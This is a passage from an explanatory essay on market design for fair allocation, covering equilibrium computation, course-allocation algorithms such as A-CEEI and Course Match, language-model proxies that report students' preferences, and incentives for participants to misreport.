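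$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_i \log \Big(\sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1, \;\; \sum_i x_{ij} = 1.$$

This is the Eisenberg–Gale program with equal budgets and the added constraint that each person's probabilities add up to one. It is still convex, so fast algorithms exist. For Ana, Ben and Cara, its solution is the first of their two equilibria, where the product of utilities is 0.2, compared with 0.136 in the second.

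In other cases, the extra constraint makes the effective budgets unequal. Suppose there are only two slots, A and B. Ana values them at 1 and 0, and Ben values them at 1 and 0.5. In the equal-budget market, A costs 2 tokens and B is free, so each person gets a half chance of each slot. Ana's utility is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.75. If Ana instead gets A with probability $x$, the product of their utilities is $x(1-x/2)$, which rises until $x=1$. Nash bargaining therefore gives Ana slot A for certain and leaves Ben with B. The program's multipliers price A at one token and B at zero, so in effect Ana spends a whole token and Ben spends nothing.

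Ben values Ana's slot at twice his own. According to Panageas and colleagues, Tröbst and Vazirani proved that nobody values another person's lottery at more than twice their own, so Ben's case is the worst possible. The fast algorithms come arbitrarily close to that guarantee, and their allocations are exactly efficient.

| Method | Fast in the worst case? | Envy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hylland–Zeckhauser prices | no known algorithm | none | exact |
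| Approximate prices, Liu and colleagues | yes | at most about 0.146 on a 0–1 scale | no other assignment gives everyone over 0.146 more |
| Nash bargaining | yes | another's lottery worth at most about twice one's own | exact |
| The algorithm of Garg and colleagues | yes | none | no other assignment multiplies everyone's utility by over 1.44 |

A factor of two is a lot to give up if the market is meant to prevent envy. Unlike the equal-budget market, Nash bargaining also depends on where each person's utility scale starts. If Ben's agent reported that slot B was worthless, the two would share A equally, and his true utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The algorithm of Garg and colleagues looks like a better substitute when envy is the main concern.

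### Bundles and chores

When agents receive bundles of whole items, Othman and colleagues proved that finding the approximate equilibrium in Budish's theorem is PPAD-complete, and that achieving a smaller clearing error than the theorem guarantees is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are also widely believed to have no fast algorithm, and an equilibrium with the smaller error may not exist. Rubinstein showed in 2018 that Budish's problem remains PPAD-complete even if budgets may differ by some fixed percentage.

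The prices are hard to compute because the budgets are kept nearly equal. If the budgets were very unequal, the market would work like a serial dictatorship, which a computer can run quickly.

Chores can have many equilibria, but an approximate one can be found quickly when disutility is linear. Shant Boodaghians, Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury and Ruta Mehta published an algorithm for this in 2022, and greater precision adds only moderately to its running time. It uses the fact that the equilibria are critical points of the product of people's disutilities. The problem is harder if some people can't do some chores. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* proves that it is then NP-hard to determine whether equilibrium wages exist. Even when a simple condition ensures that they exist, finding them is PPAD-hard.

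### Clearing a course market on a laptop

The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that "if your laptop cannot find it then neither can the market". In 2023, Budish and colleagues presented an algorithm for course allocation that is not guaranteed to succeed but works well on real data.

1. The algorithm sets all prices to zero and draws each student's starting budget at random. In the speed tests, these budgets were between 1.01 and 1.03.
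2. At the current prices, it works out which schedule each student would choose at every budget within 0.01 of their starting budget.
3. An integer program, which searches for the best combination of whole-number choices, picks a budget for each student from that range. Its goal is to bring total demand as close as possible to the supply of seats.
4. If demand matches supply exactly, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it raises the prices of oversubscribed courses and lowers those of undersubscribed ones, in proportion to the mismatch, and returns to step 2.

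Prices move in small steps, so a student's choice can change at only a few points within the range. With the step size used in most of the speed tests, each student has at most 11 options.

The example with two diamonds and two rocks shows what step 3 does. Suppose the prices have reached 101, 60, 40 and 0, Ana drew a budget of 100.5, and Ben drew 100.2. Both choose the small diamond and the pretty rock, and the big diamond is left over. The program may change each budget by up to 1 token, so each person has three possible outcomes: the big diamond and the ugly rock with a budget of at least 101, the small diamond and the pretty rock with at least 100 but less than 101, and the small diamond and the ugly rock with less than 100. Two of the nine combinations clear the market, one in which Ana gets the big diamond and one in which Ben does.

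The program can also enforce a rule that nobody may envy a person who drew a smaller starting budget. Ana drew the larger one, so the rule excludes the combination in which Ben gets the big diamond. The program raises her budget to 101 and lowers Ben's to 100. (The rule is also meant to discourage misreporting, which the same paper tests separately.)

Solving integer programs is NP-hard in general, but modern software solved these quickly. Checking for envy took longer. With 3,000 students there are about 4.5 million pairs, so the algorithm checks all of them only once every ten rounds and before it accepts a final answer. In the other rounds, it checks only pairs where envy has already appeared. This and some shortcuts for ruling out envy made each round about 300 times faster on average.

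Budish and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from a law school with about 500 students and 125 classes, and on two datasets from large business schools with several thousand students each, the larger of which had around a thousand classes. On one problem, the algorithm reached zero clearing error in under a minute, while the previous commercial method had not finished after four hours. When a basic version of the new algorithm reached zero, the methods without the integer program still had average errors above 30. The new algorithm solved even the largest problems in under an hour on an ordinary laptop, while the older method needed a day on a fleet of cloud servers.

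Most of the improvement came from adjusting budgets as well as prices. Earlier work had also recommended adjusting a single price whenever that reduced the error most. On real data, adjusting all prices together worked better, even though the error sometimes rose for a while. An algorithm that must reduce the error at every step can get stuck.

These results are strong evidence that course allocation is much easier than the worst case. The hardness proofs use markets containing groups of participants with carefully chosen preferences, which you would not expect to find in a business school. But the evidence comes from a few schools, all clients of Cognomos, a company that sells the technology and whose founding directors include Budish and Othman. Running times also varied greatly between schools.

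Prices could be harder to compute in markets for AI agents. An agent might need a specific combination of chips, data and software, and someone who controlled many agents could submit preferences designed to slow the algorithm down. An organiser therefore needs a time limit and a fallback. One possible fallback is the older commercial method, which raises prices until no course is overfull, then lets students take turns using extra tokens to fill the empty seats. However, students who go early in that last stage may have an unfair advantage.

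### Markets with millions of agents

The number of different goods may matter more than the number of agents. Saeed Alaei, Pooya Jalaly Khalilabadi and Éva Tardos showed in 2017 that exact equilibria of the lottery market can be found in polynomial time if either the number of kinds of good or the number of kinds of participant is fixed. This would cover a million agents competing for 20 types of computing slot, but not a million agents, all of different kinds, competing for a million distinct items. Even in the cases the theorem covers, the polynomial's exponent can be impractically large, so it doesn't guarantee that a real system would finish on time.

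When items cannot be divided, Budish's bound on the market-clearing error does not depend on the number of participants, so the error hardly matters when several million units are for sale.

Many computers could easily share the work in each round, because each agent's best bundle depends only on its own preferences, its budget and the prices. At a step size of 0.002, a course that is always oversubscribed by one seat needs 500 rounds to reach a price of 1. With a million agents, that takes 500 million calculations. Comparing every pair of agents for envy is less practical, since a million agents make about 500 billion pairs. An organiser could avoid the comparisons by requiring the final budgets to stay in the same order as the starting ones. Nobody could then envy a person who drew a smaller budget, but clearing the market exactly might become harder.

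Taking an hour to compute prices is fine for courses that last a semester, but too slow for compute that changes hands every minute. Google's internal market, which adjusts its prices about once a minute, suggests that an organiser could start each round from the last round's prices and accept that the market is always slightly out of balance.

### Who can check the prices?

Checking prices is much easier than finding them. Once the organiser publishes the prices, an agent can check whether its user got the best affordable bundle. In the lottery market, the agent does this by solving a small linear program, and the best lottery never needs more than two items. A student choosing five courses out of 50 has about 2.1 million possible schedules, which a laptop can compare in seconds. If the prices are only approximate, an agent can calculate exactly how much its user lost.

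An agent can't check on its own that everyone else faced the same prices and had the right budget, or that the published totals match what people received. An auditor needs access to all the reports and allocations to check this.

Even a full check of the equilibrium wouldn't show that an organiser had chosen the second equilibrium in the slots example to help Cara. To prevent this, the organiser would have to commit to the algorithm and its random numbers before seeing any reports, and let the auditor run it again. A rerun would have been expensive when it took a day on a fleet of servers, but it is reasonable to demand one now that it takes under an hour on a laptop.

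## Can people's preferences be reported accurately enough?

Every guarantee so far, from the absence of envy to the maximin share, applies to preferences as participants or their AI agents reported them. An auditor can rerun the algorithm to confirm that the prices fit those reports, but cannot tell from this whether the reports match what people want.

Honest people can easily get these reports wrong. A student picking five courses out of 50 would have to rank all 2.1 million possible schedules to describe their preferences fully. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that if people can value bundles in any way, the number of bids an auction needs to guarantee full efficiency grows exponentially with the number of items. Practical markets therefore ask for much less and make assumptions about the rest.

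### When a bid is also a guess

Many business schools have used bids as a substitute for stated preferences. Sönmez and Ünver (2010), in *Course Bidding at Business Schools*, analyse a simple bidding system close to the University of Michigan's. Every student gets the same number of points to divide among courses. The registrar goes through all the bids from highest to lowest and grants each one if the course still has a seat and the student still has room for it.

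The registrar uses bids both to decide who has the stronger claim to a seat and to measure how much each student wants the course. But a sensible student bids the number of points she expects to need for a seat, however much she wants the course. Columbia and Berkeley advised students to bid "a token point or two" on courses that they didn't expect to fill up.

Suppose a student has 1,001 points and can take five of six courses. She values her favourite at 150 and the others at 100 each. She is sure her favourite will have empty seats, so one point is enough to get in. For each of the others, she thinks 200 points would give her a 70% chance of a seat, and 250 points an 80% chance. Her best plan is to bid 1 point on her favourite and 200 on each of the others, which gives her an expected value of 474.8. Bidding 250 on only four of them would give her 470.

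There is a 17% chance that all five of her large bids succeed. Her schedule is then full before the registrar reaches her bid of 1, and she misses her favourite course although it has seats left. This can happen even when she bids as well as she can, because the registrar wrongly treats her lowest bid as a sign of her weakest preference.

In another example, three students compete for three courses with one seat each, and each student likes two of the courses almost equally. Two students put nearly all their points on their second choice because they think it will be easier to get. The auction gives all three students their second choice, when it could have given all three their first.

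Sönmez and Ünver propose asking students for a ranking as well as bids. Students apply to their favourite courses, each course provisionally keeps the highest bidders, and rejected students apply to the next course on their list. With the same bids as before, the three students would all get their first choice. The student with six courses would always get her favourite, which would raise her expected value to 483.2.

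She would still have to guess prices when she chose her bids. In A-CEEI, a computer finds the prices and spends the tokens, so students only have to describe what they want. That is simpler in principle, but the description now has to include all the information the market needs.

### What Wharton asked its students

Wharton used an auction with several rounds of bidding, and its students reported low satisfaction with it. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, describe the replacement, a practical version of A-CEEI for a school with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. Students report their preferences shortly before the semester begins. Course Match then solves billions of small optimisation problems in its search for prices, and extra stages make sure that no course exceeds its hard limit. (A course might aim for 36 students but meet in a room with 40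 seats, so the school can choose either number as the limit.)

The designers worried about feasibility and computing time, but also that students might not be able to report their preferences correctly, in which case A-CEEI would solve the "wrong" problem. They therefore put effort into the reporting language. As *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) explains, a student gives each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses. The software values a schedule $S$ at

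$$v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} v_j + \sum_{\{j,k\} \subseteq S} a_{jk},$$

where $v_j$ is the value of course $j$ and $a_{jk}$ is the adjustment for having both $j$ and $k$. If Ana values two courses at 60 and 50 and adds 30 for the pair, the two together count as 140. A large negative adjustment tells the software that she wants one or the other but not both.

The reporting language can't express every preference, because it lets people adjust the value of pairs of courses but not of larger groups. Suppose three courses are worth 20 each to Ana, and completing all three earns a certificate worth another 90. The closest she can get is to add 30 to each pair, which gives the right total of 150 for all three. But the software will then value any two of them at 70, when they are worth only 40 without the certificate. If she can't afford the third, it may buy her two of these courses instead of two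 others that are together worth 60.

A student could also run out of patience, because 350 courses make 61,075 pairs and a preference such as "keep my Fridays free" affects many of them.

Budish and colleagues mention some schools that only ask students to rate courses as "favorite, great, good, fair", then convert the ratings into utilities with a hand-tuned formula. If the formula counts these ratings as 4, 3, 2 and 1, a favourite course with a fair one is worth as much as a great course with a good one, even if the student prefers one pair. The speed tests of the newer algorithm treated students' reports as their true preferences, so zero clearing error meant that the seats matched reported demand.

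Course Match was both fair and efficient in its first two semesters of full use, according to Wharton's summary statistics. These statistics depend on the preferences that students entered, so they can't show whether those preferences were accurate. The surveys are better evidence of that, since students compared their experience with what they really wanted. Satisfaction and perceived fairness both rose substantially after Course Match replaced the old auction. However, the before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the old auction was easy to improve on.

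### Testing the reports against direct choices

*Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment with Wharton students, run before the school adopted Course Match. The experiment used students' real preferences for course schedules. Market experiments usually tell participants what each item is worth and pay them accordingly, but participants could then simply copy the assigned values into the form, and the experiment would not test how accurately they report their own preferences.

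An experimenter can't use reported preferences to judge the outcome if the reports may be wrong. So after the students had reported their preferences for A-CEEI and taken part in a bidding-points auction like Wharton's, they chose between pairs of schedules. Some pairs compared a student's own schedules under the two mechanisms, and others compared the student's schedule with someone else's, which tested directly for envy.

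On balance, students preferred their A-CEEI schedules, and there was less envy than under the auction. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, report that students saw the new mechanism as fairer and that the experiment led to its adoption.

Students' reported preferences were accurate enough for the pseudo-market to outperform the auction, but some of their direct choices contradicted their reports, and the reporting mistakes did meaningful harm. Students made little use of the pairwise adjustments and sometimes seemed to make outright errors. They also found it easier to report which of two courses they preferred than how strongly they preferred it.

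The software can choose the wrong schedule for a student who ranks her courses correctly but misreports the gaps between their values. Suppose Ana's true values for four courses are 90, 60, 35 and 10, and she reports 90, 70, 40 and 10. She prefers the first and last courses, worth 100 to her in total, to the middle two, worth 95. But the software will rank the middle two higher, because their reported values add up to 110, against 100 for the first and last.

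The experiment therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that A-CEEI with imperfect reports did better than an auction in which students also had to guess prices. A-CEEI could still do much worse than it would with perfect reports, and a different market, or one with a worse form for reporting preferences, might not beat the auction.

### Letting the software ask questions

If people find it easier to choose between two schedules than to put numbers on courses, the organiser can use those choices to correct the numbers. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, by Ermis Soumalias and others, adds this to Course Match. Students first fill in the usual form, and the software trains a neural network for each student to predict how much they value any schedule. It then asks the student to choose between pairs of schedules it has picked, and adjusts the network to fit the answers. The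 final A-CEEI calculation uses the network's predictions as the student's preferences.

The link between answers and values is a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of choosing schedule $S$ over schedule $T$

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v(S)-v(T))}}.$$

If the two schedules are equally good, the probability is one-half, and it approaches one as the gap between them grows. Many answers can therefore reveal how large the gaps are, even though each answer is only a choice between two schedules.

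In simulations by Soumalias and colleagues, 20 of these questions raised the value of a student's schedule by 14.2% over the form alone. The simulated students made mistakes on the form about as often, and about as badly, as the students in the Budish–Kessler experiment. But the gain depends on students answering the questions more accurately than they fill in the form, and it fell by half when they answered 16% of the questions incorrectly. Soumalias and colleagues think real students would nearly always answer correctly. That seems plausible when the schedules differ a lot and less so for close calls, though mistakes on close calls also do less harm.

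### A language model as the student's proxy

An AI agent could answer many more questions than a student would be willing to. In the 2025 system, a student still fills in the form, then writes one description of what they want. They might write that they prefer labs in the morning, that two courses go well together, or that they need one of two overlapping courses to graduate. A language model reads the description and answers about 300 comparison questions for the student.

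Before choosing a schedule, the model follows a template that has it list the courses in each one, match them to the student's stated preferences, and consider which courses complement or replace each other. With the template, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered about 72% of comparisons correctly, and the value of students' schedules rose by 19.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to just under 60%, and the 3.3% gain in value was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using ChatGPT to answer, or to both write and answer, gave gains of 21 to 22%.

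An accuracy of 72% is low for someone acting on your behalf, since tossing a coin would score 50%. The system compensates by limiting how much a wrong answer can affect training. Suppose the network gives probability $p$ to the answer it receives. Ordinary training penalises it by $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a few wrong answers can distort the whole network. The system instead uses the penalty $(1-p^q)/q$, with $q$ between 0 and 1, which can never exceed $1/q$. With the ordinary penalty, the gain was only 8.3%. Concentrating the questions on schedules that might plausibly be the student's best also helped, giving nearly twice the gain of picking pairs at random.

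To see how much accuracy the system needs, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that answered correctly at a fixed rate and made its mistakes at random.

| Comparisons answered correctly | Average change in schedule's value | Runs in which the student gained |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 71.9% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 52.9% |
| 55% | −14.2% | 26.1% |

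In the last row, where answers are 55% accurate, the student would have been much better off with the original form. Soumalias and colleagues prove that a student's true values minimise the training penalty whenever the answers are more than 50% accurate, but a few hundred answers don't guarantee that the network will find those values. The settings had also been tuned for more accurate answers.

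Random mistakes at 70% accuracy (first row) allowed a larger gain than the real language model achieved at about 72%. The margin of error on the real model's result is wide, so the difference could be chance, but systematic mistakes are an obvious explanation. A language model that misreads how much a student dislikes early mornings will get many comparisons wrong in the same direction, and asking it more questions won't help.

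Nearly all these gains come from correcting mistakes students made on the form. In a test where students made about half as many mistakes, and much milder ones, the average gain was 3.9%, which was not statistically significant, and 48% of students ended up worse off. Even in the main experiment, 26% of students ended up worse off. An organiser would not want to impose the proxy on people who had filled in the form carefully.

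### What the simulations leave out

No students took part in these tests. Another copy of a language model wrote the descriptions from a list of numerical values for a simulated student, with instructions to leave out the numbers. The descriptions were therefore based on complete preferences. Real students may forget to mention a requirement, contradict themselves, or not know what they think of a course until they see it in a schedule. Shorter descriptions still worked in the simulations, but they were also summaries of complete preferences, whereas a student's own account may be incomplete.

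Every course also had unlimited seats. This isolates how well the system learns one student's preferences, but because students don't compete for seats, the 19.3% doesn't measure any effect on prices or envy. In a real market, better reports might reveal that many students want the same few seats. The prices of those seats would then rise, and some of the gain would disappear. But better reports could also help the market find trades it had missed, so the gain in a real market could be smaller or larger.

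Soumalias and colleagues found that the language models did worst when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs. This is a problem because Budish and Kessler's students also had trouble expressing how strong their preferences were. If a student writes that a course is "really important" and a free Friday "would be great", someone still has to decide how many free Fridays the course is worth.

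Newer models should narrow some of the gap. In a small pilot, OpenAI's o1 model answered over 80% of comparisons correctly, but the researchers stopped because it was too expensive. For each student's comparisons, the model had to read about 100,000 tokens and write nearly as many. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave language models interviews with real people and had the models predict those people's answers to a social survey. The predictions matched the answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Those models had real people to imitate, but the task did not involve choosing between bundles. An equal-budget market would face a separate problem if some participants had better proxies than others.

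Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make more market designs feasible by making it easier to find out what people want. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Answering it for course allocation would take something like the Budish–Kessler experiment with language models added. Students would see the schedules their proxies got them and say whether they would have preferred another.

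### Envy-free on paper

In the lottery for cluster slots, Ana and Ben valued slots A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0, while Cara valued them at 1, 0.8 and 0. Suppose Cara's agent overlooks the fact that midnight suits her nearly as well as now, and reports 0.2 for slot B. All three reports are then identical. Prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0 clear the market, and at those prices the participants appear to be indifferent between several lotteries, so the software might assign them like this:

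| | Chances of A, B, C | Value according to the reports | Value to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 3/8, 1/8, 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| Cara | 3/8, 1/8, 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.475 |

Cara's tokens were worth as much as anyone's, but her agent spent them on the wrong thing. She would value Ana's lottery at nearly twice her own, so she envies Ana. The two could swap without making Ana worse off, so the allocation is also inefficient. Neither problem shows up in the reports, where every lottery is worth 0.4 to everyone.

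An auditor who could see all the reports would not find the error. Cara's agent would also miss it if it checked whether she got the best lottery within her budget, because it would use the same mistaken value for slot B.

Small errors do limited damage. Suppose an agent's estimate $\hat v$ of the value of any bundle is never off by more than $\delta$. If it buys bundle $x$ when its user could also have afforded $y$, then

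$$v(x) \;\ge\; \hat v(x) - \delta \;\ge\; \hat v(y) - \delta \;\ge\; v(y) - 2\delta.$$

The user therefore loses at most $2\delta$ compared with the best affordable bundle, and envies anyone with the same budget by at most $2\delta$. Overvaluing every bundle by the same amount does no harm, because it doesn't change the choice.

The bound depends on the largest error, so a low average error can be misleading. The software searches for the affordable bundle with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick bundles that the agent has overrated. Soumalias and colleagues separately measured errors for the tenth of schedules that students valued most, because those most affect which schedule a student gets. The language model's answers cut the average error for these schedules by almost half, compared with a third across all schedules, but a considerable error remained.

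An organiser could look for the remaining mistakes by asking people directly. Once there are provisional prices, the software can show each participant the bundle their agent chose next to a few others they could afford, and ask whether they would prefer one of those. Cara would immediately pick a guaranteed slot B, which costs only half a token. The organiser could then correct her report and recalculate the prices, since her new choice would affect what Ana and Ben can buy. Checking takes each person a few minutes, so it isn't practical in a market that runs every minute.

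## Can a participant gain by misreporting preferences?

Cara lost out because her agent made an honest mistake. An agent can also misreport on purpose, and sometimes its user gains.

### Ben's profitable lie

In the first example, Ben bought both compute and data, so his valuations of 2 and 1 set their relative price. Suppose his agent claims that compute is worth 3 to him. Compute must then cost three times as much as data, so the prices become 1.5 and 0.5. Ana still spends her whole token on compute, but gets 2/3 of a unit instead of 3/4. Ben gets the rest of the compute and all the data.

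| Ben's claimed value for compute | Price of compute, data | Ben gets | True utilities (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 4/3, 2/3 | 1/4 of compute, all data | 3, 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1/3 of compute, all data | 2.67, 1.67 |
| just under 4 | 1.6, 0.4 | 3/8 of compute, all data | 2.5, 1.75 |
| more than 4 | 1.6, 0.4 | 5/8 of compute | 2.5, 1.25 |

Ben does best by claiming that compute is worth slightly less than 4, which is Ana's own value for it. If he claims more than 4, he appears to want compute more than she does, so he gets compute and no data, which is worse for him than honesty. He therefore needs a fairly good idea of what Ana wants. Ana can't gain by lying here, because her report affects the outcome only if she claims that compute is worth 2 or less, which leaves her worse off.

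In the second and third rows, the allocation is still efficient and free of envy, even by Ana's and Ben's true preferences. Ben's lie only moves some of the gain from trade from Ana to him.

### When other people hold the price

Now suppose there are ten people like Ana, ten like Ben, and ten units of each good. If everyone reports honestly, the prices are again 4/3 and 2/3. If one Ben claims that compute is worth 3, he spends his whole token on compute and gets 3/4 of a unit. The nine honest Bens buy a little less compute and a little more data, and the prices don't change. The misreporting Ben's bundle is still worth 1.5 to him. No other report would help, because at these prices no bundle that costs one token is worth more than 1.5 to him.

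Economists call someone in this position a *price-taker*, meaning their report doesn't noticeably move the prices. In this example, the lie fails even with fewer than ten people. With two of each kind and two units of each good, the same lie moves the price of compute to 1.5 and the price of data to 0.5, but the honest Ben then buys all the data. The liar gets only 2/3 of a unit of compute, which is worth 1.33 to him.

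Even in a large market, a participant can influence the price of a resource that few others want. Suppose a thousand people each have 1 token and buy compute at 1 token per unit, but only Ana and Ben want a certain specialised dataset. A unit of compute is worth 1 to each of them, and the whole dataset is worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben. If both report honestly, the dataset costs 2 tokens and each buys half, which gives Ana a utility of 1. If Ana claims that the dataset is worth only 1.2 to her, its price falls to 1.2 tokens. She then buys a sixth of it for 0.2 tokens and spends the rest on compute, which raises her utility to about 1.13. Ben gains too, but everyone else loses very slightly because the tokens that Ana and Ben no longer spend on the dataset push up the price of compute.

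### Zhou's impossibility theorem

Could a better rule remove the temptation altogether? David Gale conjectured in 1987 that it couldn't, at least for lotteries that give each person one item, and Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved a stronger version. As Anno (2024), in *Note on Gale’s conjecture in one-sided matching problems*, states the result, no rule for at least three people and as many items has all of these properties:

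- It is *strategy-proof*: nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.
- It is efficient in expected utility: no other lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- It is *symmetric*: two people with identical utilities get the same expected utility.

A mechanism can have any two of efficiency, symmetry and strategy-proofness. The Hylland–Zeckhauser market is efficient and symmetric, random priority is symmetric and strategy-proof, and a fixed picking order is strategy-proof and efficient.

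Anno's proof uses a case that fits the three cluster slots. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all value slot A at 1. Ana and Ben also have some use for B but none for C, while Cara has some use for C but none for B. Anno shows that a rule with all three properties must give each of them a one-third chance of A. Efficiency then requires that whichever of Ana and Ben values B more gets a two-thirds chance of it, and the other gets one-third. If Ana values B at 0.3 and Ben values it at 0.5, Ana gets a one-third chance of each slot, which is worth 0.43 to her. By claiming that she values B at 0.6, she would get the two-thirds chance of B and raise her utility to 0.53, so the rule can't be strategy-proof.

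An efficient lottery must depend on how strongly people want things, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Anno shows that weakening the symmetry requirement doesn't help much. A strategy-proof and efficient rule can't even guarantee everyone a lottery at least as good as an equal chance of each item, whereas equal budgets can.

The theorem proves that there is at least one case in which a participant can gain by misreporting preferences. It doesn't show how much participants can gain this way or how often.

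### Strategy-proof in the large

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a weaker standard in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). Suppose the other participants' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance of appearing. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large*, or SP-L, if for any such distribution and any $\epsilon > 0$, no lie raises anyone's expected utility by more than $\epsilon$ once the market is large enough.

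In the bidding-points auctions that business schools used, students can gain by misreporting their preferences, however many take part. A student who bids 200 points for a course when 150 would be enough wastes 50. In an equal-budget market, the software calculates the prices and charges only those prices, so a participant too small to affect them gains nothing by misreporting.

Azevedo and Budish proved that every envy-free mechanism is SP-L, provided that it treats people only according to their reports. The proof in Azevedo and Budish's (2018) *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”* splits the gain from a lie into two parts. Let $t$ be a participant's true preferences and $t'$ the false ones. Let $m$ be the mix of everyone's reports, and $U(t', m)$ the true value to this participant of what someone who reports $t'$ gets. The expected gain from reporting $t'$ is then

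$$\sum_m \Pr(m \mid t)\,\big[U(t',m) - U(t,m)\big] \;+\; \sum_m \big[\Pr(m \mid t') - \Pr(m \mid t)\big]\,U(t',m).$$

Suppose one of many Bens considers reporting Ana's preferences. The first sum holds the mix of reports fixed and compares what people get by reporting as Ana with what they get by reporting as Ben. This difference is how much Ben envies Ana, so it can't be positive in an envy-free market. The second sum is the benefit of changing the mix by adding one Ana and removing one Ben. If 10,000 people are each equally likely to be an Ana or a Ben, the number of Anas typically varies by about 50 either way, so one more barely changes the odds of any particular total. The second sum shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of participants.

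A-CEEI is only *envy-free but for tie-breaking*, since students may envy those who drew larger budgets. Azevedo and Budish show that this is enough to limit the gain from misreporting in a large market. With many participants, the budgets drawn by people who report Ana's preferences (the Anas) and by people who report Ben's (the Bens) will be spread over the range in much the same way. If the range is divided into ten equal bands, a Ben in any band does at least as well, by his own preferences, as the Anas in the band below. On average, the Bens can therefore envy the Anas only by about the equivalent of one band, and the bands can be narrower when there are more people. The bound on the possible gain shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many participants.

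Kornbluth and Kushnir show that their course market with priorities is also SP-L. They use a version of this theorem from *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* that compares students only with others who have the same priority in every course.

### What the theorem can't promise a real school

The size of the guarantee depends on how many people have the rarest type of preference. If preferences are drawn at random, a growing market eventually has many people of every type, but a real market may have only two people who want a particular dataset.

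No school has enough students for the theorem to apply to course schedules. Budish and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the theorem requires far more students than possible types, where a type is a complete ranking of schedules. If a schedule is five courses out of 50, the number of possible rankings has about 12.5 million digits. Even if students could only give each course one of four ratings, there would be about $10^{30}$ possible reports.

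So the theorem guarantees nothing useful to a school with 500 students. Lies may still be unprofitable there, but somebody has to test this.

### Searching for lies in real course data

Budish and colleagues ran that test on data from three business schools, each with about 50 classes. One school had about 150 students and the other two had about 500 each. Budish's earlier check, done before they had their faster algorithm, had covered only two students and four courses.

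They treated each student's actual report as the truth and searched for a more profitable one by *hill climbing*:

1. Start with the true report.
2. Multiply or divide the value of one course by a fixed factor, and try this for every course. The factors were 16,000, 800, 40 and 2.
3. Run the market five times with each altered report. Keep the one that gives the student the highest average utility, measured by the true report.
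4. Repeat until no change to a single course helps.

With only five runs, many of the apparent gains were luck, so the researchers counted a lie as profitable only if its gain was statistically significant over 100 runs and again over another 100.

They made two assumptions about what the student knows. In one, the student knows everyone else's report but not the random budgets. In the other, she knows only what students at her school tend to want, so each run draws a new set of classmates from the real students.

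They tested three versions of their A-CEEI algorithm. The first adjusts budgets without any rule about envy, the second forbids envy of anyone who drew a smaller starting budget, and the third applies a stricter "contested" rule. To check that their search could find profitable misreports, they also ran it on the Harvard draft, which students can manipulate.

| School | Student knows | No envy rule | Ordinary envy rule | Contested envy rule | Harvard draft |
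|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | all reports | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Small | typical reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 (9.0%) |
| Ivy League | all reports | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Ivy League | typical reports | 20 (7.4%) | 11 (4.7%) | 0 | 117 (20.7%) |
| Third school | all reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |
| Third school | typical reports | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 0 | 64 (21.6%) |

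Each entry gives the number of students with a profitable lie, followed by their average gain in utility. Under the draft, the search found profitable lies for about 13% to 44% of students, so it can find them where they are common. Under A-CEEI, it found almost none at two of the schools.

The Ivy League school was different. Budish and colleagues write that about 7% of its students could gain by misreporting when there was no envy rule, though 21 out of about 500 is closer to 4%. They don't know why this school stood out, but it had two courses so popular that their prices exceeded some students' entire budgets.

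### How the lies worked

To understand the misreports, the researchers repeated the search with simpler preferences, in which each student wants the five courses with the highest total value. They then reduced their findings to small examples, which also work with Ana and Ben.

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last seat in a popular course, and neither wants anything else. Ben falsely lists a cheap course that is already full as his second choice. If he misses the popular course, he will take the cheap one and put it over capacity. The software searches for budgets that avoid overfilled courses, so it raises Ben's budget above Ana's and he gets the popular seat, even if she drew the larger budget. He only needs to know that the second course is usually cheap, which he could learn from past prices.

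The ordinary envy rule is meant to stop this, but it creates another way to gain by misreporting. Suppose Ana can also do a research project with her adviser, which has unlimited places and therefore a price of zero. The project is worth 60 to her, and the popular course is worth 50. Ben wants the popular course most, and his true second choice is the cheap, full one. Ana drew the larger budget, but the software will lower it if the rule allows, so that Ben gets the popular seat and stays out of the full course. The rule does allow this, because Ana prefers her project to Ben's course and so doesn't envy him.

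If Ana claims that the project is worth only 40, she appears to envy Ben, so the rule blocks the change to the budgets. Blocking the change improves her chances of getting both the popular course and the project, for a total value of 110. She risks nothing, because the project is free and she will get it anyway.

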